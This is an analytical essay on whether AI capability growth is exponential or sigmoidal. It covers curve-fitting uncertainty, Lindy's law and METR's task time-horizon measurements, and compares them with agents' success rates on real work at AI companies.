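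A curve of average loss is much less useful for predicting a jump in the ability itself, because it does not show at what loss a particular skill will appear. Developers can train several small models with different seeds and track the share that learn the skill. If no model has learned it yet, they have no share to track, and a forecaster can say little more than that the skill has not appeared at the scales tried so far.

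Economic thresholds fall between these cases. The agent's expected success rate can be read from the capability curve, but the required rate depends on wages, the cost of checking and the harm done by mistakes. Employers often know those figures long before any agent is good enough, so they can work out the required rate in advance, just as engineers who know a service's timeouts and retry rules can work out the load at which it will collapse. An analyst who has only test scores could forecast every score correctly and still get the date of adoption wrong by years. In the example above, a cheaper way to check the work had the same effect as a full year of improvement in the agent, but it would not have appeared on any chart of AI capability.

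## Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Casado thinks that growth in the AI industry keeps looking exponential in its early stages and then turns out to be sigmoidal. If the two curves look alike at the beginning, neither Casado nor his opponents can use early data to determine whether growth has a ceiling or how high it is.

### How a logistic curve hides its ceiling

Early on, a logistic curve with ceiling K, inflection point m and doubling time d closely follows the exponential E = K × 2^((x − m)/d). Substituting E into the formula for the logistic curve gives y = K / (1 + K/E), which is the same as

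1/y = 1/E + 1/K.

Multiplying both sides by y and rearranging gives

(E − y)/E = y/K.

A logistic curve starts out close to an exponential, then falls below it. The gap, as a fraction of the exponential, exactly equals the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 5% below the exponential, and nobody will notice that gap if each measurement can be off by 10%.

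In practice the gap is even harder to see, because analysts don't know the early growth rate and have to estimate it by fitting an exponential to the data. A slightly longer doubling time in the fit hides most of the gap. The table shows an exponential fitted to six error-free measurements of a logistic curve, taken one early doubling time apart.

| Share of ceiling at last measurement | Gap below early exponential | Largest gap from fitted exponential | Fitted doubling time too long by |
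|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 22% |

Even in the last row, where the quantity has reached its inflection point, an exponential passes within about 11% of all six measurements.

The height of the ceiling strongly affects later growth. Suppose a quantity on a logistic curve stands at 1 today and had an early doubling time of seven months, the rate METR found for AI time horizons. If the ceiling is K, the inflection point is 7 × log₂(K − 1) months away. That is about 22 months for a ceiling of 10, 46 months for 100, and 70 months for 1,000.

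| Months from today | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| −12 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 36 | 35 | 26 | 8.0 |
| 48 | 116 | 54 | 9.3 |

The three curves never differ by more than about 10% over the past two years, but four years from now the highest is more than 12 times the lowest. The current growth rate also does little to identify the ceiling, since today's doubling time would be 7.8 months with the lower ceiling and 7.1 months with the higher one.

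### How uncertain an estimated ceiling is

The gap equals y/K, so the ceiling K is today's level y divided by the gap. When the gap is small, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the estimated ceiling. If the gap is 5%, give or take four percentage points, the ceiling is between 11 and 100 times today's level. If the error is five points instead, the data don't rule out growth without a ceiling.

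Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured this uncertainty by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. This is useful for a market that is already filling up, but by the halfway point percentage growth has already slowed considerably. The rule also assumes that the quantity follows a logistic curve, which is often disputed.

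Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drew on more than 15,000 fits to real data and warned that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. To compensate, he made several fits with different weights on the data points and kept the one with the highest ceiling. Ten years later, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low, though he pointed out that this was within the expected error.

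Modis thought that before fitting a logistic curve, forecasters should have a reason to expect one, namely that something is multiplying and competing for a limited resource. He also accepted a good fit to a large section of the curve as a justification after the fact. AI capability doesn't clearly meet his main condition, because it is hard to say what is multiplying or what limited resource it is using up.

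### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics meet Modis's condition well. Infections multiply, the number of people is limited, and health authorities count cases every day. If early data could reveal a ceiling in any field, they should do so for epidemics.

In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to forecast the peak of the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, people who could catch the virus moved into lockdown at one rate and came out of it at another, for example because they had essential jobs. If enough people stayed in lockdown, infections would peak and decline. Otherwise the epidemic would slow for a while and then grow exponentially at a lower rate until it ran out of people to infect.

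A forecast using data up to 29 March gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring infections to a peak. The likely outcomes ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Infections peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed most remaining businesses on 30 March, after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% estimate was wrong.

The slowdown in growth did not indicate what would follow. With the middle values of Castro and colleagues' estimates, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about 31, but the lockdown never brings infections to a peak. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to that slowdown would have forecast a ceiling, because a logistic curve cannot represent growth that slows down and then continues. Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from a version of the model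 in which the lockdown fails, their method still gave it a 3% chance of succeeding. Even after the real peak, their estimates of when the wave would end spanned about three months.

Studies of other epidemics also found turning points much easier to recognise afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-shaped curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points only five to ten days after they happened. Shortly after the last one, the estimated final number of cases in the second wave rose from 223 to 271 within four days, then settled at about 249.

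*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which examined Zika in Brazil, likewise found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and local mosquito numbers drop to a low level from May each year, so the researchers could infer that the epidemic would probably turn before then. This improved the forecast in a way that more weeks of early case counts could not.

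### Better fits and withheld data

The best logistic curve always fits the data at least as well as the best exponential, because a logistic curve with an extremely high ceiling is practically an exponential. The logistic curve also has a third constant, which can make it fit noise. If the last two measurements happen to be low, the fitted curve will flatten to match them. People sometimes cite a sigmoid's better fit as evidence that growth is levelling off, but the better fit alone doesn't show this.

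Statisticians therefore require a more flexible curve to fit better by some margin. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule, a logistic curve fitted to ten data points must reduce the squared error by at least 18% to justify its extra constant, or by 45% in the small-sample version. Passing this test is evidence that growth slowed during the period. It is much weaker evidence of a ceiling, as the Spanish epidemic shows, and it does not show how accurately the fit has located one.

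A better test is hindcasting, in which the forecaster withholds the most recent data. Using several cut-off dates guards against a lucky choice. It also helps to compare the curves with a very simple forecast, such as the forecast of no change that beat most of Sood and colleagues' models. A forecast published in advance is more convincing still, because having seen the later data can influence which curves a forecaster chooses to test.

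These tests can detect a nearby ceiling but not a distant one. In the seven-month example, a ceiling of 10 lowers the level after one year by 19% compared with the exponential, which careful measurement might detect. A ceiling of 100 lowers it by only 2%. If the exponential fits better in a one-year test, a sceptic has good reason to give up a ceiling of 10 but not a ceiling of 100, even though a ceiling of 100 would bring the inflection point within four years.

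### Ceilings called too early

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, collects several forecasts that leveled off too early. Its leading example is a sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons earlier that year, and the others are official projections of solar power and birth rates.

The solar projections come from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. According to Alexander, who relied on a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, each edition expected annual additions of solar power to level off or even dip, but they kept growing. If annual additions are constant, total capacity rises in a straight line, as an S-curve does around its inflection point, so each edition in effect placed the inflection point in the present. The agency describes these projections as scenarios based on assumed policies, not as forecasts.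 That is a partial defence, but anyone who used them to plan a power grid would still have been badly misled.

Alexander says that the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon reach a floor, but that in many countries they kept falling. South Korea fits his description. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Demographic Trends Continue to Decline* (2022) reported that the country's population was following the UN's most negative projections.

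South Korea's forecasters made the same mistake several times. An article from the Asan Institute, a research institute in Seoul, forecast about 1.7 children per woman by 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"* recounts that in 2016, when the rate was 1.18, the national statistics office projected a rebound the following year. In 2019 it projected a low of 0.86 in 2021. By 2022 the rate was 0.78, and the office was projecting a low of 0.70 in 2024. In December 2023 it gave up on an early rebound and forecast a further fall to 0.65 in 2025, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. But births rose by 8,300 in 2024, according to Birthgap, a website about fertility.

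Assuming that birth rates will soon stop falling can also lead a forecast to put the population peak later. *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They found no country where the long-term decline in fertility had clearly stopped, and forecast that world population would peak at 9 billion in 2056. The UN's 2024 projection was a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The two forecasts differ largely over when birth rates will stop falling, and nobody will know for decades which is better.

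Alexander picked these cases because they were embarrassing, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters predict a ceiling too early. Intel made the opposite mistake when it expected clock speeds to keep rising and they leveled off.

### The airspeed record

Alexander also gave an example of a trend that did stop. In 1939 a Messerschmitt set an airspeed record of 755 kilometres per hour, and by 1965 a Lockheed YF-12A had raised it to 3,331, so the record had doubled about every 12 years. A Lockheed SR-71 raised it by 6% in 1976, to 3,530, and nobody has beaten that since. If the record had kept doubling at the earlier rate, it would now be over 100,000 kilometres per hour, more than twice the speed needed to escape the earth's gravity.

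The airspeed record had grown through stacked S-curves, as jets replaced propellers and better jets replaced earlier ones. Alexander argues that it stopped growing because ramjets, which use an aircraft's forward speed to compress air, reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The second reason is more convincing. The SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, and the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at 7,274 kilometres per hour in 1967. A bomber carried the X-15 into the air, so its flight doesn't count as the official record.

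The ceiling therefore had more to do with money and the rules of the contest than with physics. A forecaster in 1965 could have anticipated it by asking who would pay for a faster aircraft that takes off under its own power, but not from the curve of past records, which had just reached its steepest stretch.

### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

For forecasters without such knowledge, Alexander proposed Lindy's law, which he summarised as saying that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. He dated the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so the law gave seven more years, and he put the chance that the trend would end within two years at 22%.

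The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the argument leads to the same figure. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if its whole life is shorter than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, a trend of age a continues for at least another t years with probability

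a / (a + t).

This probability is one half when t = a, so seven more years is the median. Alexander called it the average, but the distribution has no finite average. The average is the sum of the chance of survival over all future years. The period until the trend is 14 years old adds about 4.9 years to that sum, the period from age 14 to 28 adds another 4.9, and every later doubling of the trend's age adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit.

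Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that people use the name for two incompatible versions of the rule. If the average remaining life always equals the current age a, the chance of surviving to a total age T is (a/T)², rather than the a/T of the other version. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. Alexander's wording suggests this version, but his 22% figure comes from the other one.

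Ord shows that the rule holds approximately even if a trend has the same risk of ending every year, as long as we don't know what that risk is. The longer the trend survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along.

### Objections to the rule

Gott thought of his rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. He also applied the rule to 44 shows running in New York on a day in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. But that range for the remaining lifetime runs from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times the current age. For a seven-year-old trend, it extends from about two months to 273 years, so the forecast can easily be correct but too broad to be much help.

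The physicist Carlton Caves objected to the derivation itself. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he agreed that something we find in progress is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life, as long as we don't know its age. Once we learn the age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. To illustrate this, he found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog drawn at random from a whole sample. All six dogs died before reaching twice their age at the time of the offer, so Caves would have won every bet.

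Caves accepted the rule only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale. His earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticized Gott for dismissing the process of gathering and weighing information. AI forecasters have information of this kind, such as how long a data centre takes to build and how fast spending is growing. Alexander agrees that such knowledge is better than the rule, and he offers the rule only to people who distrust forecasts based on that knowledge. Few people are too ignorant about AI to identify a relevant time scale, and those who are should not be very confident in any forecast.

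Ord shows mathematically that the rule still holds if a trend's yearly risk of ending rises slowly, but fails if that risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in later life. If each further year of AI progress needs several times as much money as the last, the risk of running out of money might also rise exponentially. Whether it does depends on investors and costs, and can't be inferred from the trend's age.

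The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists the discoveries that led to modern language models. Most of them would be reasonable starting points for the trend.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 years | 3% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
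| The transformer, the network design behind language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| Models that reason before answering, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Casado said that AI had progressed steadily for about 80 years, which would give an even lower figure than the one in the first row. A forecaster can get almost any answer between 3% and 50% by changing what counts as the trend.

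It is also unclear what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up. His 22% is therefore the chance that the AI trend changes shape in any way within two years. The chance that it levels off in that time is lower if some of the possible changes are accelerations.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies the rule to the wooden carts in which swimmers once changed their clothes. The earliest evidence of them dates from 1735, and they had almost disappeared by the early 1920s. In 1820 the rule would have predicted that they would last until 1905, which was slightly too early. In 1900 it would have predicted 2065. For anything that ends, the rule underestimates the remaining time during the first half of its life and overestimates it during the second. The overestimate is largest just before the end,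 when a warning would be most useful.

### Building a bend into every model

Other forecasters argue that every growth model should include a bend, because no growth in the physical world continues forever. People who see an exponential on a chart may forget that it has to end. Forecasters who include a ceiling also have to say where it is, so others can criticise the choice.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish where to put the bend in the curve. A ceiling chosen by a fitting program will probably be too low, for the reasons Modis gave. If the real ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, leaving it out of a two-year forecast makes little difference. In the seven-month example, including it would lower the result by about 1%, whereas wrongly assuming a ceiling of 10 times today's level would cut the forecast in half.

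The two defaults are compatible if the forecaster treats the ceiling as unknown and gives a range. Alexander put the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some alarming level, and asked them for either a model or a reason to reject Lindy's law. Under that law, however, the trend has an even chance of ending within seven years, which partly supports his opponents. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 4,096-fold in seven years. Anyone who confidently forecasts that much growth needs a model as much as the people Alexander criticised.

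Such a model doesn't have to be precise to be useful. With a seven-month doubling time, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only about 23 months. If engineers and economists could show that the limit lies between 100 and 10,000 times today's level, growth would pass its inflection point between four and eight years from now, provided the early doubling time held until then. The height of the plateau would still be uncertain by a factor of 100.

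## The dispute over the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-documented measure for testing a sigmoid against an exponential. Unlike a percentage score, it can keep growing as long as there are longer tasks to try, so a plateau would reflect a limit in the models rather than the scoring. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and concluded that AI had already passed its inflection point, but METR has since measured several stronger models.

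### From human working times to a trend

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish it as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. The 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* included 66 very short ones as well as research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours.

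Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. This S-curve runs across tasks of different lengths for a single model, and it has no bearing on whether progress over the years is sigmoidal.

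METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, but the model's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which is equivalent to assuming exponential growth. In March 2025, the line showed that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's researchers extended the line and forecast that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

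### Faster growth and too few long tasks

The doubling time soon shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up might not be general.

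Measuring the best models became harder as they improved. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and called for longer ones. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which gave new estimates for 14 models that mostly fell within the old margins of error. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved so many of these tasks that its horizon was hard to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, so a few results on the longest tasks can move the crossing point a long way. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this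 set of tasks.

Sparse data had been a problem earlier too. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours because METR had only six such tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests.

Two later analyses tested how much the results depend on METR's assumptions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and counted failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons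 by the same number doesn't affect it. The doubling time would change if METR had given harder tasks to faster people, which would make long tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The other analysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than three-minute ones. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger improvement. Some of the apparent exponential growth below half an hour came from the tasks METR happened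 to have. Above 30 minutes, Fithian's curve was close to METR's assumption, so the flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since 2025.

METR published a longer and more varied set of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress but growing difficulty in measuring it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

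### A sigmoid with a ceiling of a few hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR had dismissed the sigmoid too quickly. They fitted a logistic curve over time to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

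A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fitted date also implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated one hour and 32 minutes for o3 and one hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, two models from around that time. The fitted curve must therefore level off between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues compared how far five curves missed METR's estimates. The table shows the square roots of their mean squared errors, which are typical errors in minutes. The three "two-part" curves treat base and reasoning abilities separately.

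| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 5 minutes |
| Two-part, sigmoids | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two-part, flexible curves | 23 minutes |
| Two-part, exponentials | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid fits far better than METR's exponential in the table, but the comparison favours it in two ways. It has an extra constant, and Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise the error that the table reports. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a factor-of-two error the same weight for weak and strong models. The table measures errors in minutes, so the early models hardly count. A curve that predicts two minutes for a model with a two-second horizon is wrong by a factor of 60 but by less than two minutes, whereas a 5% error on a two-hour horizon is six minutes. The sigmoid's advantage therefore comes almost entirely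 from the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in roughly a straight line.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that comparing their two-part model with METR's curve "is not rigorous" because their model had more parameters, and that the comparison was unfair because the two were fitted by different methods. They had also tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They considered both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

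### Base and reasoning abilities

Their second model gives a reason for expecting a slowdown, which the single sigmoid doesn't. It multiplies two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability comes from larger networks, more data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem before answering, and counts only for models that do this. Each ability follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, the combined record looked exponential because reasoning became the main source of growth just as gains in base ability began to slow.

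Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version in which several sigmoids, with evenly spaced inflection points, multiply one another. Early on, each contributes equally to the growth rate, so three sigmoids grow at three times the rate of one. As each levels off, its contribution disappears, and the overall growth rate falls from three units to two, then one, then almost zero. In the earlier example of stacked S-curves, by contrast, growth stayed close to exponential because each new technology had a ceiling eight times as high as the last. The fitted model allows a temporary speed-up when reasoning arrives, but it includes no third technology, so growth must eventually plateau. Ge and colleagues acknowledged this and left it to others to judge whether another breakthrough was coming.

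Evidence from individual companies partly supports the split. In a comment from November 2026, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, looked at Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had adopted large-scale reasoning training later. That fits the idea that reasoning is a separate source of progress, but growth at both companies settled at the faster rate and did not flatten, as a sigmoid eventually would.

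### What the next models did

There was already evidence against the single sigmoid when the paper appeared. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, but Ge and colleagues' data ended with the previous model. Including Opus 4.5 would have raised the ceiling of their curve. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the first model to appear after the analysis did not fit the curve.

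The table compares METR's estimates with two exponentials that start from GPT-5. It takes a working week as 40 hours.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.5 hours |
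| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 8.3 hours | 22 hours |

Opus 4.6's horizon was at least three times the implied ceiling, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was well above it. Astra's horizon was more than ten times the ceiling. METR changed its tasks during this period, and the figure for Astra comes from press reports, but neither is likely to account for a gap that large.

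The two-part model took longer to test because its forecasts were almost the same as those of METR's exponential until July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's task length every seven months gives about seven hours by then. In the two-part model, reasoning was by then at its inflection point and base ability was well past its own, so task length could at most roughly double from there, to about 14 hours. Astra reached nearly three times that limit in September 2026.

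METR's original exponential was also wrong, because it underestimated progress. Its seven-month doubling time would have given Astra about eight hours, a fifth of the estimate. Casado had doubted parametric trends in general because their constants may not hold beyond the data. That doubt was justified here, but the constant changed in the direction he had not expected.

The failure counts against a ceiling of a few hours, and against announcing an inflection point just because a curve fits recent data well. It is very little evidence against a distant ceiling, which would barely affect early data. If the ceiling were 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work, a model at 40 hours would be only 1% below the exponential. METR, which doesn't mention the paper, rejects a logistic fit to the trend for the same reason and reports no sign of a slowdown.

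Ge and colleagues dropped the question mark from the title for the version at ICML, a machine learning conference. In the abstract of *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, they still say that the inflection point has passed. They also call for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts, which is easier to agree with. Such an evaluation needs a published curve with a fixed date for each new model's horizon, like the one they supplied.

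### Tests and real work

A different objection is that METR's measurements, even if accurate, don't describe ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. METR itself warns against reading it that way. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

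The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has begun to publish data on its own researchers' use of agents, using a method described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI system reads records of the work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes. Agents often needed help, and researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band.

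OpenAI followed this with a second report in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated success rates without any intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied so much with the kind of work that no single time horizon can describe all of it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

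### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures, and similar ones from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company (the 80% horizon) with the length the benchmark trend implies for the same models. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The figure from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. A further estimate, for the best models on 1 September, was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

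OpenAI's published rates broadly support the first figure. If we take the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a logistic curve like METR's through the two October rates, the curve reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. This is an extrapolation, since both bands are far longer than that, but it is close to Naam's figure.

The benchmark side of the comparison is less reliable. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's combined index into METR horizons instead of using horizons METR had measured, and the results depend heavily on the choice of conversion. If the ratios of 33 and 41 were also calculated from the 12 and nine minutes, they imply benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours. That is believable, because METR's measured 80% horizon had reached three hours by April, and doubling every 3.6 months would take it to seven or eight hours by September. To reach 26.7 hours by then,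 it would have had to double about every six weeks. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore much better supported than those of 133 and 177.

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At a 50% success rate, the curve through OpenAI's October figures gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. The working week that METR's new tasks suggest for Astra is about 18 times as long.

Naam also argued that AI's performance is improving much more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, and that the gap is widening. The same calculation for March and October gives mixed results.

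| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

Progress was very slow at 80% success, as Naam says, but at 50% it was faster than METR's original trend and only somewhat slower than the latest one. These estimates come from two bands, and the tasks changed between March and October. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would exaggerate the agents' improvement. They may also have delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

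Naam's critics raised three objections, which he answered in an addendum. They said that Epoch AI's index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks researchers request might be impossible. The third objection could matter a lot. METR checks its tasks and times people on most of them, but a researcher who asks an agent to find a bug may not know whether there is one. If a fifth of the requests in each band were impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be about 58% and 44%. The 80% horizon on those tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% horizon would rise proportionally less, from 2.2 hours to 4.1.

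Even if Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are right, they are not evidence of a ceiling. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmark, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, or later if it improved more slowly. The success rates would support Casado's view only if they stopped rising, but between March and October they doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other. The comparison does show that reading METR's chart as a forecast of when agents can work unsupervised gives a date that is much too early.

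### Who underestimated progress

Like Ge and colleagues, other forecasters expected too little. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The table gives some of the numerical forecasts, several of them from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

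| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

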